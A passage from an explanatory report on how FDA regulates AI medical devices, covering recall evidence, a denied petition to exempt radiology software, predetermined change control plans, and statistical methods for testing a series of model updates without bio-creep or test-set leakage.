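| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a reported study had about three times the raw recall rate of devices with one, but most of the difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other device features. After adjustment, devices with no information about a study had 1.39 times the hazard of recall of those with a reported study, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.84 to 3.52. The data are therefore compatible with no effect. The investigators still describe this as an association because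 they had decided to count any factor with at least an 80% probability of raising the risk.

Hardware had a much stronger association with recalls. FDA recorded recalls for 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of software-only devices. A CT scanner with an AI function that sharpens its images may need no diagnostic study, and it has many more parts that can break than software alone. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so if such products are common among devices without a study, they would account for at least part of the pattern the team found.

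Lin and colleagues list 113 recalls of 40 devices, for causes including low battery life, a probe handle that could crack, and grease that left marks on head scans. A diagnostic accuracy study would not have detected these faults, but it might well have detected the low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and led to another recall. Their survey also found 489 adverse event reports for 36 devices, covering 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death, though such a report does not establish that the device caused the harm.

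Recall data can also miss a real effect. A hospital will notice a scanner that stops working, but may never notice that its software misses one tumour in five instead of one in ten. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that the manufacturer had not labelled as recalls, and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. With only 43 or 60 recalled devices to analyse, these studies justify closer scrutiny of unvalidated products but do not show that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls.

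### The petition to exempt some radiology software

While researchers were asking for more evidence, the radiology software maker Harrison.ai petitioned FDA in October 2025 to stop reviewing some new products before sale (docket FDA-2025-P-5560). The petition covered four types of device: software that detects suspicious findings, software that helps to diagnose them, software that does both, and triage software that alerts a specialist to urgent scans.

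According to the American College of Radiology's comments to FDA (ACR, 2026), a company with one earlier clearance for detection or diagnosis software could sell further products of these types without a new 510(k). For triage software, the earlier clearance would have to be for triage. Existing special controls would still apply, including any requirement for performance testing, but FDA would no longer check the results before sale. In exchange, companies would have to monitor performance after release and sell only to sites that trained their users.

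In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai estimates that AI assists with about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe or Asia-Pacific. It adds that the country may be short of as many as 42,000 radiologists by 2033. The company describes software that can look for more than 100 findings in one scan, but its nine US clearances cover only 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CTs. It blames the evidence requirements, especially multi-reader studies, and endorses other commenters' proposals that FDA rely mainly on standalone tests and accept more foreign data.

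Most of the 45 or more comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) objected that success with one product is poor evidence for another, since a model that reads mammograms well may do badly on lung nodules. It also argued that radiology AI can fail without anyone noticing and that monitoring of devices after release is still underdeveloped, so premarket review may be the only independent check. The National Center for Health Research's *Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices from FDA Regulation* (2026) cited older detection software for mammograms, which clinics adopted widely before a large study found that it improved neither sensitivity nor specificity in practice.

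ACR took a more conditional position, suggesting changes in case FDA granted the petition. It noted that 510(k) summaries, the main public source of information about these products, would no longer be available for exempt ones, and asked for a public model card in their place. It also gave the petitioner some support on reader studies. It suggested that FDA could consider requiring good standalone accuracy, instead of proof that the software improves readers' performance, when use is limited to people qualified to read the images unaided.

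FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026, and these products still need 510(k) clearance. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, the agency argued that the exemption would be against the public interest and that FDA had no legal power to grant it. One issue was whether users could readily detect a change that made a device less safe or effective. According to the petition, radiologists could do so by looking at the images. FDA replied that a radiologist often cannot tell a true alert on a screening mammogram from a false one without a biopsy. Carey also reports FDA's objection that companies would judge whether their own monitoring plans were adequate, and the agency would have no way to evaluate them.

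FDA had put on hold every submission it later cleared under one product code, and both sides cited this in their arguments. FDA took it to show that even experienced manufacturers submit inadequate performance evidence, while Harrison.ai took it as a sign that the requirements themselves need another look. The figure is consistent with both readings. Choosing between them would require knowing what FDA found wrong with each submission, which the published accounts of the letter do not include.

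FDA suggested that manufacturers could achieve some of the petition's aims through predetermined change control plans. Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but replied that such plans, as FDA now administers them, do not reduce the amount of evidence needed to bring software with many findings to market initially.

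## Writing a predetermined change control plan

By default, a manufacturer must make a new submission for a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of an authorised device. It only has to record smaller changes in its quality system (its procedures for controlling design and production) and, if the device has premarket approval, include them in a periodic report to FDA.

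Retraining a diagnostic model often changes which patients it misses, so a company that retrains every year could need a new FDA submission every year. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* presents predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) as FDA's attempt to help with this problem.

With a predetermined change control plan, FDA reviews planned changes and their tests in advance, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a further submission as long as it follows the plan. Agency staff stressed in the webinar FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025) that plans are optional.

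FDA authorises a plan only as part of its decision on a device. A manufacturer can discuss a draft with the agency beforehand, and can add a plan to a device already on sale by making a new submission. If FDA and the manufacturer cannot resolve problems with the plan, FDA may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. An authorised plan belongs to one version of the device. After a significant change that the plan does not cover, the manufacturer must resubmit the plan with the modified device. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission too.

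If a manufacturer makes a planned change but departs from the agreed method, it will probably need a new submission. Selling the changed device without one would generally make it legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA could respond with a seizure or an injunction.

The details below come from the December 2024 text of the FDA guidance, which was reissued in August 2025, so anyone drafting a plan should check the wording against the current version. The FDA web page for the current version describes the same three-part plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, list a decision flowchart and example scenarios among the guidance's contents, and the December text has both. Both versions predate the quality-system rules of 2 February 2026, which incorporate the international standard ISO 13485.

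### Which changes suit a plan

FDA recommends that a plan include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and that are meant to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. It mentions three types that may be suitable:

- Better measured performance, from retraining on new data of the same kind and from the same patient population.
- New inputs or compatible equipment, such as images from another maker's scanner or, within limits, a new variable such as the patient's age.
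- Certain changes in use, such as adapting the device to a subgroup of its original patients after collecting more data on them.

FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices, four of which appear here:

| Device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care software that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
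| Skin lesion software for primary care | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet set specifications | Using thermal images, or selling a version to patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Retraining to raise sensitivity, and adding X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition at particular sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

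The 2022 statute requires a changed device to stay within its intended use, and a cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. FDA generally also wants changes to stay within the device's indications for use, which describe the condition and patients more specifically. It occasionally makes exceptions, such as allowing the indications to name an additional device that works with the product.

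FDA listed additional types of modification among its revisions to the 2023 draft, but Baumhardt (2025) found in *Small Change* that the types FDA considers suitable had changed little.

A plan must state whether people or software will implement each change. FDA says it will consider plans with automatic updates but recognises their extra complexity, and it suggests limiting how far the software may change itself. The manufacturer must also specify whether every site will get the same update. If hospitals will get different versions, the plan should describe the local conditions that justify a change, and the labelling should describe each site's version. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review that covers the August 2025 guidance, cautions that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or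 unrestricted replacement of a model.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change, the reason for it, the performance the manufacturer expects afterwards and how often updates will happen. An entry such as "Improve the algorithm using real-world data" would be too vague, because nobody could tell which test the change had to pass.

The second part, the modification protocol, says how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. FDA recommends four components:

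- Data management covers where new data will come from, which patients they will include, how experts will establish the reference standard and how the manufacturer will keep test data away from developers. It should also explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data as patients and medical practice change.
- Re-training covers which parts of the software may change and what prompts the work, such as a certain amount of new data or observed drift. If the manufacturer plans to alter the structure of a neural network, it should justify each alteration.
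- Performance evaluation covers the tests that decide whether the manufacturer can release a change.
- Update procedures cover how the new version will reach users, what the manufacturer will tell them, how it will monitor performance and whether it can restore the old version.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change individually and of all the changes together. Two changes may each be safe alone but interact badly. For example, this could happen if the manufacturer retrains a model mainly on images from old scanners and then makes it available on new ones.

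### What FDA asks about testing

FDA wants the manufacturer to test the whole device, including any hardware that the software controls, and to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one. Comparing only with the most recent version could miss small losses in performance that accumulate over several updates. The manufacturer should also justify any difference from the tests it used for the original device, and consider whether testing on stored cases is enough or people need to use the new version.

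The measures should show whether improving one aspect of performance has made another unacceptably worse, as when higher sensitivity lowers specificity too far. FDA also asks about high-risk subgroups and difficult cases. Even if a change is meant to improve only one aspect, the device must meet its specifications for any other aspect that the change might affect.

FDA wants the acceptance criteria to be specific numbers whenever possible, and asks for the clinical considerations behind them. The statistical test should match the claim. In the intensive-care example, the modified device must have a significantly lower false-alarm rate than the original device and non-inferior sensitivity. FDA also asks how the manufacturer will choose the sample size, handle missing data, and account for disagreement among the experts who set the reference standard. FDA sets no general sample size, non-inferiority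 margin or significance level, so the strictness of a plan depends on what the manufacturer proposes and the reviewers accept.

Test data should be as independent as in a first study. A manufacturer that plans to reuse them should explain how it will prevent developers from learning too much from earlier results.

If an update fails its test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update. FDA allows another test if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, which is reasonable if, for example, a fault corrupted some of the image files. But a company that interpreted this exception broadly could keep testing a poor update until it passed by chance, so a careful plan would define in advance which faults justify a repeat.

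### What users learn about an update

FDA recommends that manufacturers disclose in the labelling that the device uses machine learning, that it has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It should leave out changes that the manufacturer has planned but not yet made, because users might think the device already includes them.

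FDA also asks whether users can decline an update, and whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on the new version and tell patients and users about the results. Rerunning the data could identify patients whom the old version wrongly cleared, but it may also produce new false alarms about healthy patients.

### A plan for a chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a company sells software that finds suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, so that radiologists can read those images first. The authorised version has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 90%. The company plans to retrain it every year to reduce false alerts, and to make it work with another manufacturer's X-ray machines.

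FDA recommends a traceability table when a plan has several changes, so that reviewers can see which methods apply to each one. The agency's sample contains only cross-references to other parts of the plan. This invented version includes the main details:

| Planned change | Data management | Re-training | Performance evaluation | Update procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrain each year to reduce false alerts | New X-rays from at least six hospitals; test images from different hospitals, held by a contractor; three radiologists set the reference standard | Same network structure, new weights; starts once 20,000 new X-rays are available | Test on 420 patients with a collapsed lung and 1,600 without; specificity must be higher than the original's, and sensitivity no more than 5 points lower than that of the original or current version | Staff release the update to all hospitals, with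 new labelling and release notes; old version kept in case of problems |
| 2. Add another maker's X-ray machines | Same process, with images from both makes of machine | None; only the step that standardises images may change | Test on about 890 patients with a collapsed lung for each make, and a similar number without; sensitivity and specificity no more than 5 points lower on the new machines | Same as for change 1, plus a new list of compatible machines |

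For change 1, both versions of the software read the same images, so the figure of 420 patients with a collapsed lung comes from the earlier calculation for paired tests (a five-point margin, 10% disagreement and 90% power). The 1,600 patients without a collapsed lung give similar power to show an improvement in specificity from 90% to 92%, if the versions disagree on 6% of them. Hospitals seldom X-ray the same person on two machines, so for change 2 the company has to compare separate groups, which requires more patients with a collapsed lung.

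Suppose that in the first year the original version detects 370 of the 420 collapsed lungs, the retrained version detects 366, and the two disagree on 34 of them. The measured loss of sensitivity is 1.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 1.8. The update passes this criterion despite missing four more collapsed lungs. If it had missed 12 more, with the same number of disagreements, the interval would have extended to a loss of 5.6 points. The company would have had to keep the original version, even if the update had greatly reduced false alerts.

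The impact assessment should cover the two changes together. If the company adds the new machines first, it should probably test every later retrained version on their images too, because retraining could improve results on one make of machine and worsen them on the other.

### A real update under an authorised plan

Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs, from CT scans. FDA authorised it with a PCCP through the De Novo route. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. The research team includes staff of the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

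Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network of a different type, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out). If any of these is missing, the software uses the version 1 model. The plan required version 2 to meet the original endpoints (sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%) and to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure.

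The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 identified three more patients with the disease and gave three fewer false positives. It passed easily, and any loss of performance in these patients is likely to be small. However, the study does not show that version 2 is better.

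The 10-point margin seems generous. If sensitivity fell by 10 points from 41%, the software would miss about a quarter of the patients it now finds. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues explain that the margin was based on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1, which was 31%. A smaller original study would have had a wider interval and so justified a larger margin. A margin based on the harm of a missed diagnosis would not depend on the size of the study.

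The study that supported the original authorisation used the same 300 patients. None of them were in the training data, but the company already knew how version 1 had performed on them. The team acknowledges that this was not a new, independent validation, but argues that comparing versions on a fixed set of cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for each update. That is true, but the comparison provides weaker evidence than testing on new patients would.

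### How many plans exist, and what the public can see

Plans are still uncommon among AI devices. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Innolitics' *April 2026* (2026) reports plans for three of that month's 27 authorisations. Devices with plans include Apple's irregular rhythm feature and Beacon Biosignals' sleep-staging software.

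*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* gives the largest recent count, 170 devices with predetermined change control plans up to April 2026. The count covers devices of every kind, including some without AI, because the 2022 statute is not limited to software. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that former FDA official Brendan O'Leary found roughly three dozen in 2024. If the two counts are comparable, the total more than quadrupled in about two years.

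FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the results of the Dabek survey. Among devices with a plan, 90% of summaries listed the changes, 83% mentioned a modification protocol, 74% a notification plan and 72% an impact assessment. Of the devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions and 30% used direct correspondence. A hospital that relies on the labelling may miss an update unless somebody checks the labelling for changes.

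These figures show only whether each element was present, and a summary can mention a protocol without giving the margin or the sample size. The radiology review graded the detail in the summaries of 34 AI devices on an eight-point scale. Scores ranged from 0 to 8, with an average of 5. None of the summaries described continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would lead to retraining. For nine devices, the summary differed from FDA's database, and the reviewers resolved the discrepancies by hand. The full plans may contain much of the missing information, since manufacturers can withhold trade secrets from the public versions.

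Even a complete summary would show only what the manufacturer had planned. The manufacturer does not file a submission for an update made under a plan, so FDA does not post a new summary with the test results. The Fibresolve results are public because the team published them.

### Why plans are narrow

Critics object that a plan covers only what the manufacturer thought of when it wrote the submission. If hospitals later ask for something else, or a better method appears, the company needs a new FDA submission. This particularly affects companies such as Harrison.ai that want to add many findings to one product. In FDA's feeding-tube example, the manufacturer still needs a new submission when it trains the software to detect collapsed lungs, even though it uses the same images and achieves the same accuracy.

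FDA must decide in advance whether the device will remain safe and effective after each planned change, and it believes that most changes to the indications for use would be difficult to assess this way. I find this convincing for a new use. When a manufacturer retrains a model for the same task, the original study provides a reference standard, a baseline and some idea of how much harm an error causes. Detecting a new finding may require a different reference standard and different thresholds, which FDA has not yet reviewed.

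The argument is weaker for technical changes that don't alter the device's use, and FDA is more flexible about these. It accepts that more comprehensive testing could support a broader set of changes, and the Fibresolve plan allowed a new type of network and three new inputs.

It is unclear how far narrowness explains the low number of plans. Dabek and colleagues say the barriers have not been identified. Cost could also be a barrier, because a manufacturer has to design and defend tests for updates it may never make.

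## Testing an update, and keeping error under control over many updates

When a manufacturer updates a device under an authorised plan, no regulator checks the test results before release. The manufacturer's own test therefore has to be reliable, both for a single update and over the many that a plan may allow. Testing one update is a standard statistical problem, but testing a series is harder because a device can become much worse even if every update passes a well-designed test.

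### Testing one update

The most efficient design is to run the old and new versions on the same patients. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of about 90%, and its manufacturer tries a retrained version on 337 patients who have the disease:

| | New version detects | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version detects | 287 | 16 |
| Old version misses | 11 | 23 |

The two versions give the same answer for 310 of these patients, so only the other 27 (8%) affect the measured difference. If the new version loses b cases and gains c cases among n patients, then:

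difference = (c − b) ÷ n

standard error = √[b + c − (c − b)² ÷ n] ÷ n

Here the new version is 1.5 percentage points worse, with a standard error of 1.54 points. The 95% interval extends to a loss of 4.5 points (1.5 + 1.96 × 1.54), so the update passes if the non-inferiority margin is five points. If the new version had lost 17 cases and gained 10, the interval would have reached 5.1 points and the update would have failed.

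The number of diseased patients needed is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (q − d²) ÷ (m + d)²

In this formula, q is the share of patients on whom the versions disagree, m is the margin and d is the true change in sensitivity, which is negative for a loss. As before, z₁ is 1.96 for a one-sided type I error of 2.5% and z₂ is 1.282 for 90% power. If the versions have the same true sensitivity and disagree on 8% of patients, n is 10.51 × 0.08 ÷ 0.0025, which rounds up to 337.

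If the manufacturer tested each version on separate patients, the formula would be:

n per version = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ m²

With a sensitivity (p) of 90%, this gives 757 patients with the disease for each version, or 1,514 in total. If a fifth of the people enrolled have the disease, the paired study needs about 1,700 people and the unpaired one about 7,600.

The manufacturer has to estimate the disagreement rate in advance, and if the estimate is too low, the study will be too small. At 16% disagreement the study would need 673 patients, and with 337 an equally good update would pass only 63% of the time. The number of patients needed also depends on the true change in sensitivity. It is 525 if the update is one point worse and 171 if it is two points better.

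Careless work can make a bad update more likely to pass a non-inferiority test, because many mistakes make the two versions look more alike. Drug trials have the same problem when patients do not take their assigned treatment. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a worse drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. For a diagnostic device, errors in the reference standard can have a similar effect. Suppose one in ten patients labelled diseased is actually healthy, and both versions do equally well on healthy patients. A real five-point loss in sensitivity will then look like 4.5 points on average, and the chance of accepting it rises from 2.5% to about 5%.

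### How errors accumulate

Suppose a manufacturer tests ten updates, each on new patients, and each update is five points worse than the version it would replace. Each has a 2.5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. With 40 such updates, it is 64%. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give the general formula as 1 − (1 − η)ᴳ, where η is the chance that one bad update passes and G is the number of updates. This probability approaches 1 as G grows.

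These figures assume that every update is unacceptable. If only two of the ten were, the chance of releasing at least one of them would be about 5%. Very bad updates also seldom pass the test above; one that loses seven points would pass about once in 2,000 attempts. However, G counts every update tested, including those that failed, so it could be 20 for a company that released only three.

A simple remedy is to divide the permitted error among the planned tests, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. With ten planned updates, each test is allowed a type I error rate of 0.25%, and the chance of accepting any unacceptable update stays below 2.5%. Each test would then need about 535 diseased patients rather than 337. That is a substantial increase, but a manufacturer that updates its device once a year could manage it.

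### Bio-creep

A stricter significance level does not prevent losses that the margin allows. An update that lowers sensitivity by two points is acceptable under a five-point margin, and it passes the 337-patient test about half the time. If the manufacturer compares each update only with the last version, six such updates that pass will lower sensitivity from 90% to 78%, which would take about 12 attempts on average. The device would then miss 22 of every 100 patients with the disease instead of 10, even though every test worked as designed.

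This is bio-creep, a term from drug trials. If drug B is non-inferior to drug A, and drug C is non-inferior to drug B, drug C may still be considerably worse than A. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials of the older drug, and not just on a later comparison between two active drugs. For a device, the equivalent is to compare every update with the version that the regulator authorised:

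| Update | True sensitivity | Chance of passing against the last version | Chance of passing against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 86% | 50% | 10% |
| Third | 84% | 50% | 0.4% |

The table assumes that the versions disagree on 8% of patients each time. In practice, a version several updates later would probably disagree with the original more often, so the manufacturer would need more patients to show that a good update is acceptable.

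Comparing an update only with the original also ignores any gains made since. Suppose earlier updates raised sensitivity from 90% to 95%. A later update that lowers it back to 90% would pass a comparison with the original nine times in ten, even though it doubles the number of missed cases.

FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original and the most recent version. This limits how far performance can drop below the original level. If performance has risen from 90% to 95%, the comparisons also prevent a sudden fall back to 90%, but not a gradual one in steps of one or two points. To prevent a gradual fall, the manufacturer would have to compare each update with the best earlier version, or with all earlier versions.

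The size of the margin also matters. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published drug trials, points out that sponsors may choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials. Device manufacturers have the same incentive, because doubling the margin cuts the required sample size by three quarters.

### Policies for approving a series of updates

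The 2019 paper by Feng and colleagues treats the whole series as one statistical problem. They assume that a company can propose any change it likes, including a harmful one, and ask which automatic rule should decide whether to release it. In their simulations a new version is acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity is more than five points lower and at least one of them is higher. They compare six rules, four of which are simple:

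- Fixed: never update the device.
- Blind: release every update.
- Baseline: release any update that is acceptable compared with the original, testing at the 5% level.
- Reset: release any update that is acceptable compared with the current version, also at the 5% level.

Only Fixed limits the total error from repeated testing, but it also prevents any improvement. Feng and colleagues therefore designed two more rules, aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR, where aACP stands for "automatic algorithmic change protocol".

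aACP-BAC limits the bad approval count. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier, so the count includes bio-creep as well as ordinary testing errors. The policy works as follows:

1. The company proposes a version, and the policy allots it part of a fixed error budget. It also has a deadline, typically five time points in the simulations.
2. As data on new patients arrive, the company compares the proposed version with every approved version, from the oldest to the newest. It stops at the first comparison that the new version fails.
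3. If the new version passes every comparison before its deadline, the company releases it. This includes comparisons with any version released in the meantime.
4. Once the test is far enough in the past, its part of the budget becomes available again. In the simulations this took 15 time points.

Each comparison can use the version's whole error allotment. A bad version is, by definition, unacceptable compared with at least one earlier version, and the company can release it only if it wrongly passes that comparison. But repeated checks as data arrive need a correction, because each gives the version another chance to pass. The company therefore divides the allotment among them.

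Feng and colleagues set a budget that limits the expected number of bad approvals in any 15-point window to 0.2. Split evenly among 15 proposals, the budget allows a level of about 1.3% for each. Testing 15 bad proposals at 5% would allow an expected number of bad approvals of up to 0.75. The budget has to become available again eventually, or the company would run out and could never approve another update.

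aACP-BABR is more lenient towards companies whose devices are improving. It designates some approved versions as benchmarks. A new benchmark must be at least as good as the previous one on every measure and better on at least one, with no margin. The policy then limits a ratio:

expected bad approvals ÷ (1 + expected new benchmarks) ≤ 0.2

The limit is the same as under aACP-BAC when there are no new benchmarks, and with four the policy allows one bad approval on average. A second budget limits false benchmarks in the same way. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals in the denominator because a company could collect approvals by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

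### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. In the first, every proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two, so both measures gradually declined. In the second, proposals improved for 15 time points and then got worse and better in turn. In the third, the company retrained the same model on more and more data, and in the fourth it proposed large improvements every time. The table shows sensitivity, and the results for specificity were broadly similar:

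| Policy | Worsening proposals: final version | Rising and falling: final version | More data: average over time | Large improvements: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Blind | not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| aACP-BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
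| aACP-BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

Bio-creep occurred consistently under Reset in the first simulation. The company released about nine updates on average, and sensitivity and specificity each fell by around seven points. Under the two error-controlled policies, it released about one update, and they fell by roughly one point or less.

Baseline, which compares updates only with the original, did well in the first simulation but badly in the second. Once the device had improved, nearly any update was acceptable compared with the original. The company released about 42 updates, and on average more than six approvals in the worst window were bad. Reset did slightly better than the error-controlled policies in this simulation, but it fails when proposals get worse slowly enough for each loss to fit within the margin.

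The main drawback of error control is delay. In the third and fourth simulations, average sensitivity under aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR was 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points lower than under Reset, and 2.0 to 2.6 points lower than under Baseline. Feng and colleagues write that the final versions under aACP-BABR and Reset differed by 4% in the fourth simulation, but their table shows a sensitivity of 80.2% for both. Never updating was by far the worst policy in both simulations, which is a good reason not to make the rules so strict that companies stop trying to update their models.

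These results depend on a lot of data. In the first simulation, the company received data on 200 new patients with a known diagnosis at the first time point, and the number of new patients rose by ten at each later one. The total was about 239,000 patients over 200 time points. A company might collect that many for a blood test with a quick laboratory check, but probably not for software whose reference standard requires three radiologists to read each scan.

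The simulations also mostly assume that patients and medical practice stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the case where they change, which the next section covers. In *Rejoinder to Discussions on “Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software”*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) agreed with their commentators that the policies needed substantial extensions before anyone could know whether they were safe to deploy. They had already suggested in their first paper that human experts could review a device thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

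### An error budget that never runs out

Sun and colleagues use a different budget, which limits error over an AI program's whole lifetime. The programs they study carry out statistical analyses, such as deciding whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original, and are not medical devices. The r-th update gets a share of the budget proportional to 1/r², so each update gets less than the last. Because these shares add up to a finite total, the chance of ever deploying an unacceptable version stays below the limit however many updates the developer proposes.

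In the experiments, an AI developer proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. The programs were supposed to make false positive decisions no more than 5% of the time. Without validation, the rate reached 9.8% in one example and 18.3% in the other. With the shrinking budget, it was at most 4.5% and 4.4%, respectively, and the programs kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given.

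The same schedule, applied to the paired test above with a lifetime error of 2.5%, would require roughly 380 diseased patients for the first update, 770 for the tenth and 1,130 for the hundredth. The sample grows slowly, but every test needs new patients. Sun and colleagues could simulate as many new datasets as they wanted because they could specify the truth in each one. A manufacturer of diagnostic software has to find real patients and establish who has the disease, so it will be tempted to reuse the same test set.

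### How a reused test set leaks information

Suppose a developer makes ten retrained versions that are all exactly as good as the current one, and tests them on the same 337 patients. The measured differences will vary by chance, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. If these chance errors are independent, the best of the ten will look about 2.4 points better than the current version. If the developer chooses this version and reports its score from the same patients, it will claim an improvement that doesn't exist. Repeating the process with ten variants of that version will gradually adapt the software to the peculiarities of those patients, even if nobody trains it on their scans.

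Sun and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a program could pass the test every time by answering all the stored test cases correctly, yet be wrong on every other case.

A developer can learn about the test data even from pass or fail results alone. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who was told only whether each change passed. The starting model was already the best possible, so any change made it worse. The developer altered the weight on one irrelevant variable at a time and, whenever a change passed, kept going in the same direction. The simulation ran 50 tests on the same 100 observations, each with a permitted error of 10%. In 75% of the simulations, the developer got at least one inferior version approved. By the end, the AUC appeared from the tests to have risen by at least 0.02, but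 it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

That 75% reflects both the reuse of data and the number of tests, since 50 tests at the 10% level would produce many false approvals even on new data. The developer was also trying to exploit the test, which most companies would not do deliberately. But an honest developer who keeps the changes that work and drops the rest follows much the same procedure.

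### Ways to limit the damage

It is safest to test every update on new patients. For companies that reuse cases, FDA's reader-study guidance recommends further steps beyond the limits described earlier: retiring images from outdated equipment, recording all tests, including those never reported to the agency, and reporting results separately for old and new cases. If the software does much better on the old cases, it has probably adapted to them. This comparison is imprecise, though, because each group contains only part of the test set.

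Reusing the same test patients once, as in the Fibresolve update, is a modest risk. The risk would be much greater if the company also tested versions 3, 4 and 5 on those patients and used each result to decide what to try next.

Another approach is for an independent group to hold the test data and add random noise to each score it gives developers, so that a measured sensitivity of 88% might be reported as 87% or 90%. This makes it harder for developers to learn about individual patients in the test set. But the methods with mathematical guarantees need either very large test sets or a lot of noise, according to Feng, Pennello and colleagues, so they suit few medical devices.

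The team instead reports only whether an update has passed, and corrects for every update the developer might propose in response. After the first test, the developer may propose one update if the first passed and a different one if it failed. Three tests therefore involve 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible updates, and 15 tests involve 32,767. Dividing a 10% error rate equally among those 32,767 updates leaves about three in a million for each, so only large improvements would have much chance of passing.

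Three refinements make the correction less severe:

- When an update passes, its part of the error budget moves to later tests. This is legitimate when the aim is to limit the chance of making any error at all. If the approved update was good, there was no error and that part of the budget is still available. If it was bad, the error has already happened, and a second one does not change whether there was at least one.
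- Successive versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so 15 tests on the same patients offer fewer separate chances of error than 15 unrelated tests. The calculation can take this into account.
- The developer can specify in advance exactly how it would retrain the model if it ignored the test results. The closer its real updates are to this plan, the less the calculation has to correct for. A predetermined change control plan already describes the retraining method, so a manufacturer would have done much of this work.

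In a simulation with 15 tests on 800 observations, the standard correction approved two updates on average. Moving the budget after each approval raised this to 4.5, allowing for similar mistakes raised it to five, and adding the retraining plan raised it to 5.5. The final AUC was about 0.80 with all the refinements and 0.75 with the standard correction. The team also tested the methods on intensive-care records, using 500 admissions to evaluate a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. The methods ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller.

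Pass-or-fail reporting conflicts with FDA's recommendation that labelling give a device's current performance after an update. If the manufacturer publishes an exact sensitivity from the reused test set, its developers can read it too. Feng, Pennello and colleagues partly avoid this conflict by requiring, each time an update passes, that the next one show an AUC at least 0.01 further above the original's. Passing therefore also establishes a minimum improvement. A manufacturer would need a separate set of patients to publish a full estimate with a confidence interval.

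### What regulators require

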